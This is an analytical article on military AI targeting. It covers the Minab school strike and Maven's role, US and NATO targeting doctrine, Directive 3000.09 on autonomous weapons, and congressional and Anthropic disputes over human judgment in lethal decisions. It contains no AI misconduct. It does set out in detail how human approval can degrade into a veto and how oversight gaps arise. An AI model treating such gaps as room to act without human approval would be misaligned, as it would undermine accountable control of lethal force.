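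Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned it as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people who know its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often come to believe a tool does things that are not in the contract.

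This was a dangerous misunderstanding. The staff assumed the software was checking the age of the data, while the company assumed the military had checked it, so each thought its own check was unnecessary.

Humans were in the loop throughout. Under the military's procedures, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders review a target before a crew launches a missile. The Pentagon told Bloomberg News that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The Minab strike is consistent with that statement, which does not address what the person knows. The Pentagon's civilian-protection teams, severely weakened by deep staff cuts, did not review the site. The officials could not say whether such a review would have prompted a warning.

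Three sources told CNN that the US ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence before the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, some of the people in charge knew that part of the target data was too old to trust, whatever they believed about Maven.

Early accounts played down AI's role in the strike on the Minab school. Officials told the New York Times in March that AI was unlikely to be the cause, as Gizmodo noted, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* concluded that human error was the key factor. By September officials were describing an over-reliance on AI. These accounts are more compatible than they seem. The school was wrongly labelled as a naval base before Maven existed in its present form, so software did not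 make that mistake. But software let staff finish in minutes work that had taken hours, and some of them trusted it to do checks that it did not do.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Crootof compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021 that also killed civilians by mistake. She is right that such errors need no AI. But her title leaves out a point made in Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), that AI can amplify an existing failure by changing the conditions under which people exercise judgment. An old database with a few hundred wrong entries does much more damage when planners can draw 1,000 targets from it for a single day than when analysts work through it slowly.

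### The dead, and what nobody has explained

Counts of the dead differ. In March Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and Gizmodo at least 175. Egypt Independent reports that Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

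The prosecutor's figure is probably the best available. It is the most detailed, it came after a month of identifying bodies, and an Iranian official had no reason to lower it. By this count, more boys than girls died at the school, so the common description of it as a girls' school is inaccurate.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, as article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The report is not binding, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and the US government has still not publicly accepted responsibility, although some Pentagon staff knew within hours that an American missile had hit the school.

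Officials say the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike has been nearly complete for months. In October, sources said Defense Secretary Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

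Nobody has said publicly who approved this target, how long that person looked at it, or whether the screen gave the date of the imagery. These facts would show what human approval amounted to. A commander who approved the strike after seeing "naval facility" with a 2013 date beside it made a different mistake from one whose screen showed no date. It is also unknown whether Claude had any part in ranking the site. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how his company's software had helped to select targets in Iran, as Amnesty International USA noted when it called for the findings.

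### Could linked data have saved the school?

Some specialists see Minab as a reason for more automation. Several told Bloomberg News that connecting the military's systems could fix targeting errors of this kind. For instance, a program could compare every proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review.

The argument is strong for this error. An American analyst had already seen the changes, so the military only needed a link between the analyst's remarks and the database entry, not better intelligence. Software can search every archive for 1,000 sites in a day, which no human reviewer can do. After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the tool had already caught some anomalies,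 but a single unnamed source is weak evidence of how well it works.

An automatic check can save reviewers time, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sites have changed use, and the check flags 16 of them along with 49 valid targets that look odd. People then have 65 sites to examine. At half an hour each, that takes about 33 hours, or one shift for four people, instead of the 500 hours needed for the full list.

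The other four sites are not flagged, which gives the reviewers a reason to approve them without careful checking. Staff at Central Command reportedly took the lack of a warning from Maven about the school as a sign that the intelligence was sound, although Maven had no such checking tool at the time. A working tool would make that inference more reasonable and more common. Planners could counter it by sending a random sample of unflagged targets for full review, to estimate how many mistakes the check misses. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools.

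A flag also has to affect whether the target is struck. If CNN's sources are right, people had already warned Central Command about old intelligence, and the strikes went ahead. Somebody must decide in advance whether a flagged target comes off the list until a person clears it or stays on unless someone objects. In late February, with more than 1,000 targets to hit in a day, a school that stayed on the list by default would probably still have been hit.

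## The American joint targeting doctrine of April 2026

Military doctrine, the written methods that armed forces teach so that large staffs can work together, includes the rules on who puts a target on a list and who can take it off. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine for joint targeting, which is how the services together choose what to attack. Bloomberg News disclosed the revision in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a person starts an action to systems in which AI starts it and a person watches.

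The document is not classified, but the Pentagon has not published it, so the public knows only what Bloomberg reported. The account of the targeting cycle below relies on the last public edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon has updated the doctrine at least twice since, in September 2024 and April 2026, and may have changed some of the approvals.

### How doctrine differs from law, policy and orders

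Suppose an enemy command post stands beside a school. The law of war protects the school, and its proportionality rule may forbid an attack on the command post. Policy sets the limits a government places on its own forces, such as a rule that every new missile must pass a review before troops receive it. Rules of engagement might allow only a general to approve a strike within 500 metres of a school. Doctrine sets out how the staff should organise the work, including who nominates the command post as a target, who checks the nomination and in what order.

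A commander must obey the law and the rules of engagement but has some freedom to depart from doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call their doctrine authoritative but allow exceptions when a commander judges that exceptional circumstances demand them. A sentence about autonomous systems in doctrine therefore does not authorise anyone to use one. Doctrine still matters because staffs train by it, and because officers plan for the way of working it describes when they buy software and decide how many reviewers to employ.

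### The six phases and their approvals

Under the doctrine, deliberate targeting produces planned targets, and dynamic targeting handles targets of opportunity. Staff arrange to attack a planned target either at a set time (a bridge at 3 a.m.) or whenever someone locates it (a mobile missile launcher). A target of opportunity may be a depot already on file but not on the day's list, or an unexpected convoy. The same general standards apply to both, but staff may know less about a target of opportunity when they attack it.

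The joint targeting cycle has six phases, which can overlap:

1. **Objectives and guidance.** The joint force commander, who leads all the services' units in an operation, turns guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense into objectives, priorities and criteria for identifying targets. The commander also decides which later approvals to delegate.
2. **Target development.** Analysts work out which parts of the enemy's forces or industry matter most and open an electronic folder on each possible target. A board then validates the target, which means checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander can also ask the intelligence agencies to vet a target that staff might have misidentified, but their doubts do not bind the commander.
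3. **Capabilities analysis.** Specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. Nobody approves the attack at this point, but the estimate affects who may do so. If it exceeds the limit for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.
4. **Commander's decision.** The joint force commander, or a delegate, approves, rejects or changes a ranked list of targets for the coming period. The commanders of the air, land, sea and special operations forces then assign units and issue orders.
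5. **Planning and execution.** Units plan and carry out the attacks, using the steps from "find" to "assess". For a planned target, these steps confirm or cancel earlier decisions. A target that nobody expected gets its validation and its approval here, from whoever holds engagement authority.
6. **Combat assessment.** Analysts judge the damage and recommend whether to attack again. The command in charge of the operation approves their reports, and a further attack needs its own authorisation.

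The commander who approves the target list in phase 4 has great authority but probably sees little detail about individual targets. Staff normally brief the commander on a summary of the plan, so one approval can cover many targets that only other people have examined. The quality of that approval depends on the validation in phase 2, and on someone repeating the validation if the site has changed.

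The 2018 edition provides for such changes. Under it, the intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns before the decision, especially if much time has passed since validation. Staff should also keep updating the no-strike list, which covers schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Either step could have saved the school in Minab. But the edition in force on the day of that strike, dated September 2024, was unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept these provisions.

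### The new chapter and its warnings

In the passages that Bloomberg News quotes, the Pentagon describes its current systems as those "in which a human initiates actions". It envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement commonly called human on the loop. It also says that the speed of future war and adversaries' AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast, and the quoted passages do not specify a date or weapon.

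"Actions" probably includes attacks, because the word appears in a manual on choosing what to attack, and the same chapter discusses completely autonomous systems. It could also cover steps such as software sending a drone to take a second look at a building, which few people would insist on approving beforehand. On the day Bloomberg's story appeared, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) to bring commanders better information, and much of the agents' work could be of this second kind.

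Distinguishing only between actions initiated by a person and those initiated by AI also leaves out a common arrangement, used in Maven, in which software proposes and a person approves. The important change would come if proposals could be carried out without a person's approval.

In the new edition, the Pentagon warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and that relying on AI alone raises moral and legal dilemmas that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines. The doctrine does not supply those guidelines, but the president has ordered the Pentagon to update its separate policy on autonomous weapons.

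An appendix adds that automation is no replacement for human thinking. That sentence appears word for word in the 2018 edition, so it was not written in response to the new chapter or the war with Iran. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also warned in 2018 that people who receive data through an automatic feed may not know its weaknesses and may make risky decisions based on expired information. Their example was weather data, but the warning applies at least as well to the old database entry for the Minab school.

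Whatever tool they use, commanders remain responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area, and for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement. Because a commander can set priorities, effects and timing in advance for a whole class of targets, the statement makes commanders responsible for an attack without requiring anyone to look at the target first.

The Pentagon assured Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This reply and the chapter can both be accurate, because the reply concerns present practice and the chapter concerns the future. The reply contains no promise about systems the Pentagon has yet to field.

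### One missile launcher under two procedures

Suppose a truck-mounted missile launcher moves between several farm buildings, and planners prepare an attack to use once somebody finds the truck. The published quotations do not specify which steps AI would start, so the table compares the present procedure with one reading of the new chapter.

| Decision | A person starts the action | AI starts it and a person monitors |
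|---|---|---|
| Priorities and criteria | The joint force commander issues them | The joint force commander issues them |
| Validation of the launcher | A board adds it to the target list | Software adds it unless the board objects |
| Attack with high expected civilian harm | The Secretary of Defense or the President decides | The Secretary of Defense or the President decides |
| The day's list | The commander approves it | It takes effect unless the commander changes it |
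| Attack, once a drone finds the truck | An officer in the operations centre approves it | Software sends the order unless the officer stops it |
| Second attack after a miss | An officer approves it | Software sends the order unless the officer stops it |

The approvals for the validation, the day's list, the attack and the second attack all become vetoes. The commander still has to issue the criteria, because the software needs them. The referral to the Secretary of Defense or the President could also remain, but software might now produce the estimate of civilian harm that triggers it. If the estimate is too low, the case never reaches them.

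The two procedures, like Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes, differ most when nobody responds. If the officer is busy with another target, the system does not fire under the approval rule, but under the veto rule it fires a missile at whatever the software has identified as the truck.

Suppose software proposes 20 targets an hour for ten hours, and one in ten is wrong. One officer can check ten an hour. Among those, the officer approves all the valid targets and catches nine out of ten mistakes.

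| | Officer must approve | Officer can veto |
|---|---|---|
| Valid targets attacked | 90 | 180 |
| Wrong targets attacked | 1 | 11 |

The veto rule doubles the number of valid targets hit but multiplies the mistakes by eleven. Adding a second officer under the approval rule would also allow all 180 valid targets to be hit, with only two mistakes, so a shortage of reviewers is a poor reason to change the rule.

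A shortage of time is a better reason. An officer who needs six minutes to make a check cannot help if the launcher will fire in one. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 worried that targeting may move too fast for human checks, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

The 2018 edition already has a method for urgent cases. Only the joint force commander can designate a target, or a set of targets, as time-sensitive, and in doing so accepts a higher risk. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise staffs to settle as many decisions as possible beforehand, so that only a few remain when the launcher appears. A person can then still give the final approval if there is time for the remaining checks.

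### NATO's public doctrine

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* took effect in November 2021, after member nations approved it. It is public, unlike the current edition of the American doctrine. It covers political and military oversight of targeting as well as the work of commanders and their staffs. NATO described the chain of authority, apparently in an earlier edition, as having three levels: the North Atlantic Council authorises actions, a strategic commander directs them and the joint force commander carries them out.

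The council consists of representatives of all the member governments, so it is better suited to authorising a kind of action than to ruling on a single target, such as a truck. The American cycle also begins with political guidance, but from only one government, which can rule on an individual sensitive target much faster.

American commanders may have to work under both doctrines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders under an allied command to follow allied doctrine that the United States has ratified. If the United States has not ratified the doctrine, they should follow the allied command's procedures where these are consistent with American law and doctrine. The new American chapter would therefore not be enough to introduce AI-initiated attacks into a NATO operation. The allies would have to agree whether software may start an attack and which nation's officer could stop it.

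### Is a commander's responsibility enough?

Supporters of human monitoring can point out that commanders already answer for attacks they did not approve. A general is responsible for an artillery battery that fires under standing orders, and could be responsible for software in the same way.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an example of taking responsibility for a decision to fire. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force, was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

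Neither Ramos's responsibility nor his approval prevented the mistake, so the episode alone cannot show that approval is safer than monitoring. It does show that approval can help people investigate a mistake afterwards. Ramos knew what he had decided and on what evidence, so others could examine where the evidence had misled him. An officer who failed to stop one of 20 attacks in an hour can accept the blame without being able to explain why the software chose that target, and the same fault may then cause another mistake.

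The comparison with artillery is also incomplete. When a battery fires under standing orders, its officers still decide that the orders apply to the specific target, and the general's responsibility does not replace their decision. Software can start an attack without anyone having made that decision.

Ramos wants AI to inform the decision and a person to make it. He thinks software that combined his sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But all his reports supported the same conclusion, so a program with only those reports would probably have produced it too. It would have needed other evidence, such as the positions of every friendly patrol.

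He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where he thinks there is little to confuse a sensor. He rejects them for close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. His argument about ground combat is persuasive, but he is too optimistic about the air, where Patriot batteries mistook two allied jets for missiles in 2003. The decision to use autonomous weapons should depend more on how often harmless things resemble targets, and how much harm a mistake would do, than on whether the weapons operate in the air or on the ground.

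Ramos also had to decide in the middle of a battle, whereas a commander approving a planned strike through the joint targeting cycle may have hours or days. Speed is therefore a weak reason to replace approval with a veto for most planned targets, but a much stronger one when the target is a launcher about to fire.

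## Pentagon Directive 3000.09 and the order to rewrite it

In its April 2026 doctrine, the Pentagon foresees that it may need completely autonomous systems. A separate policy, Directive 3000.09, governs how it may develop, field and use them. The directive is an internal order that binds the Pentagon's own staff, and the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The latest published version is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, but no new version appears to have come out by early December.

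### Three kinds of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, however simple or advanced the software is.

- An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous one that also lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has malfunctioned.
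- A *semi-autonomous weapon system*, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon may automatically find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to impact, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as a particular formation of tanks, not a model of tank. A weapon is therefore semi-autonomous if it is sent against the six tanks on a certain ridge, but autonomous if it is sent against any T-72 in the valley.

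### Does it require a human in the loop?

Many people, including some at the Pentagon, believe that the directive requires a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a department official who cited the directive as evidence that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) likewise suggests that the update might retain human-in-the-loop requirements for lethal systems.

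The 2023 text contains no such requirement. The word "loop" appears in neither its policy section nor its definitions, and much of the document is a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets. The Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit these weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". It adds that human judgment over the use of force means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can make those decisions hours before an attack and without seeing the target.

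The official may have meant to describe practice, but "always" goes too far, because Phalanx and Patriot in their automatic modes fire unless somebody stops them. Outsiders can check little else. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found it still "largely unforthcoming".

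Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* interprets the directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It also notes that there are no reports of the US military deploying one and no Pentagon statement ruling it out. The lack of reports is some evidence that the military has not deployed one. But the directive's text gives little support to the article's interpretation, because three senior officials can approve such a weapon and nobody has to publish the approval.

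Horowitz told Schneider that what keeps people involved on the battlefield "has nothing to do with" the directive. He credits separate Pentagon guidance on the use of force, which lawyers wrote to reflect treaty obligations, and says the directive covers how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. He is mostly right, but the directive also binds users. Anyone who authorises or operates one of these weapons must use appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement, and commanders must use the weapon only in the ways approved for it.

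### What the directive does require

The directive's central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper which explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. A single rule can therefore cover both a ship's gun that has seconds to fire and a cruise missile strike planned over days. But this flexibility also makes it hard for a reviewer to identify a level of judgment that is plainly too low. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical and legal concerns about autonomous weapons, a criticism that would be hard to answer if this were the directive's only rule.

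The limit on time and area is more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. A drone that has lost its link can't get more input, so it has to break off when its time runs out or its target leaves the area. This would stop it from following a truck out of an approved area into a village. However, the directive sets no maximum, so the limit would allow a six-hour search of 500 square kilometres if the commander intended one.

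Developers must also test the weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, and look for unanticipated behaviour. After later software changes, testers must confirm that the safety features still work. These measures should reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". The U.S. Department of Defense adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

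Under the rules on controls and training, trained operators must be able to understand the display, see what state the system is in, and switch its functions on and off by a clear procedure. These rules address the kind of confusion seen in Iraq, where the Patriot director apparently overlooked that the batteries were in automatic mode.

The directive also calls for monitoring weapons in service to catch changes in their surroundings or data that require new tests. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog, which questioned ten officials who were building military AI tools. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Not all ten tools were weapons and some were at an early stage, so this does not prove a breach of the directive.

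### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins. Three officials, two of them the same as before, must approve the weapons again before they are fielded, or made available for operational use.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
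| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that displays, training and procedures allow for it |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

Before development, the reviewers also check that the weapon's design and the plan for its use account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports the reviewers.

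An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This matters for software like Scaleout's, which the company would like to release in several versions in a day. Three of the most senior Pentagon officials cannot review each version, so someone below them has to decide whether a change is substantial.

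The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from the senior review, though not from the rules on testing and human judgment:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
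- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

In the two defensive cases, the weapon may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. But a crewed aircraft is presumably materiel, so the exemption would cover a Patriot battery that mistakes a Tornado for a missile. The exemption is based on urgency and takes little account of how likely a mistake is.

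In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. A waiver removes the two approvals and the checks that go with them. The general requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review still apply, but no senior official would confirm that the developers had met them.

Congress has made it harder to change the directive quietly. The Congressional Research Service lists three laws, none of which requires public disclosure. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees of changes to the directive within 30 days, report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and notify Congress of any waiver.

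### Four weapons under the directive

The table applies these rules to a ship's gun, a radar-hunting munition, a drone that dives on a target chosen by a person, and a drone that selects its own target. Some of the examples belong to other countries, so the last column shows what would happen if the United States wanted to field something similar.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
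| Phalanx in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, while it defends a crewed ship |
| Radar-hunting munition: a missile fired at one suspected radar | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Radar-hunting munition: a Harpy sent to search an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone with terminal guidance on a target its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that chooses its own target | Autonomous | Yes |

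Radar-hunting munitions appear in two rows because their category depends on what the operator knew. The pilot who fires the missile has selected one radar, while Harpy's operator has selected a type of radar signal, which is not a specific target group.

Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that chooses its own target needs a senior review even if a pilot is on standby, as in the Swedish test. The pilot would make the drone an operator-supervised weapon, but the directive exempts such weapons from the review only when they are used for defence.

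The same attack drone airframe can also fall into different categories depending on how it is controlled. If a pilot flies it by hand to impact, it resembles the manually guided munitions that the directive does not cover. Terminal guidance makes it a semi-autonomous weapon, which has to meet the testing rules. Software that lets it look for another target if it loses the first makes it autonomous, and it then needs approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

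### Where the categories strain

An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical attack in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. At launch, this is a semi-autonomous attack on a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 kilometres an hour, each could be up to 10 kilometres away, in an area of about 300 square kilometres. Unless the drones can recognise those individual vehicles, they can only look for tanks of the same model. The directive doesn't settle whether the original selection still counts. The better reading is that it does not, because the drones would now be searching for a type of tank instead of the group originally selected. The rule on time and area would stop them only if somebody had set tight limits beforehand.

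Homing missiles raise a similar problem. The directive treats "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous when crews use procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen target. If a pilot fires the same missile towards a valley, hoping a radar will switch on, nobody has selected a target. The missile's category therefore depends on the pilot's information and discipline.

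The definitions also mix ability with intention. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only what an operator selected. Just Security's example is Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and hunt in teams. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still has to decide whether to attack. So Altius may fit the first definition by its abilities and the second by how people use it. The directive partly deals with this by requiring the senior review for any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. It does not settle the case of a weapon whose software could attack alone but whose buyer does not intend to let it. Commanders need approval to let such a weapon attack alone, but they will have a strong reason to want this in a heavily jammed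 battle.

The directive is hardest to apply to networked systems. It covers weapon systems and explicitly excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out most targeting software. A program might identify a launcher and send its coordinates to a missile battery unless an officer objects within a minute. The missile itself only flies to the coordinates it receives, but the program, the data link and the missile together can select and engage a target without further action by a person, which is the definition of an autonomous weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* therefore proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system.

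That would close the gap, but kill chains include satellites, maps and databases. If every change to one of them could trigger a senior review, the reviewers would soon be approving changes with little scrutiny. A narrower test would be whether an attack can happen without a person approving that target. Maven would stay outside the directive as long as somebody approves each nomination, but would come under it if silence counted as approval.

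Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, objects to sorting weapons by autonomy alone. At a congressional hearing in September, which Oliverio reported, he urged policymakers to consider whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. A small change in input can substantially alter the output of a system that relies on statistical inference. The directive puts Harpy, which matches radar signals against a list, in the same category as a drone that uses a neural network to classify blurred pictures. Reviewers can treat the two differently, but the definitions do not require it.

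### The order to rewrite it

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The update must take account of fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's general policy.

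That policy gives agencies competing duties, to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A weapon that a person watches and can stop would meet that definition, and so might one whose operator can only correct the next attack. The published memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", but it contains no instruction for the Pentagon to remove the phrase from the directive.

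A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update that weakened testing or review could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, to get that country's government to restrict American bases or overflights. He asked for answers within two weeks. When he spoke to NOTUS the following week, he had not received a reply.

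Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Soldiers have a strong reason to avoid weapons that may hit them, but less incentive to avoid ones that may mistakenly hit foreign civilians. The Patriot cases also show that an army can trust a weapon for years before discovering its faults.

There is a good case for frequent reviews. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any AI policy may be out of date after six months. The 2023 text already fits scattered formations and networks poorly, and a yearly review would let the Pentagon fix such problems. But a weapon may take five years to get from development to fielding, so its makers could face five sets of rules. Changes to the definitions are easier to adapt to than changes to the tests a weapon must pass.

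The 90-day deadline fell on 3 September. On 16 September Oliverio still described the 2023 directive as the rule in force, and there seems to have been no public sign of a successor by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished an update and kept it private, as it did with the April doctrine. If it did finish one, the defence committees should have received notice within 30 days. Meanwhile, it continued with its plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported a set of deadlines for the command running to October 2027.

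Emil Michael, who is one of the reviewers as under secretary for research and engineering, has repeated the old standard. He told a conference that "we have to have appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. His remark suggests that the phrase will survive, but leaves open whether the testing and the two reviews behind it will too.

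### The Senate committee's provisions

Some senators want to put the main rules into law, which the Pentagon could not rewrite alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and repeat its standard of appropriate human judgment. Weapons would also have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. It also draws on Senator Mark Kelly's proposal to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure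 ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's interest in autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the draft would forbid letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and would forbid the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, according to NOTUS.

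The bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like, as NOTUS also complains, but the committee attached specific conditions to the phrase. Systems would need human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. If such records had existed and investigators had been able to see them after Minab, they might have shown what the approver saw.

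The supervision requirement could go well beyond the directive. A weapon like Harpy, or any drone without a communications link, has no human supervisor after launch, so a strict reading would rule out the weapons that are most attractive where communications are jammed. A looser reading might count a timer that ends the search after two hours as a way to end the attack. Congress would need to make clear which reading it intends.

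The House committee's version is less detailed. It tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, according to the Arms Control Association, which said it was uncertain whether the Senate text would make it into law. The two chambers had still not agreed on a final bill in October, when National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* examined another part of the Senate draft. That month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include such safeguards.

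### Anthropic and the limits a supplier may set

The directive's wording also mattered in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In February 2026 they disagreed over, among other things, whether the military could use Claude in "fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of such weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limit. The department then labelled the company a threat to national security and excluded it from its AI plans. The exclusion still stood in early November. The Hindustan Times reports that the Pentagon was using Google and OpenAI models and Elon Musk's Grok instead.

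Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic's position was reasonable but its wording was not, because nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" covers. If the term means only weapons that nobody can override, Claude could still run a drone with a standby pilot, but not if it means everything the directive calls autonomous. He also thought the dispute was unnecessary. He said that large language models are probably unsuited to selecting targets, and that the Pentagon was neither using them to power such weapons nor discussing it.

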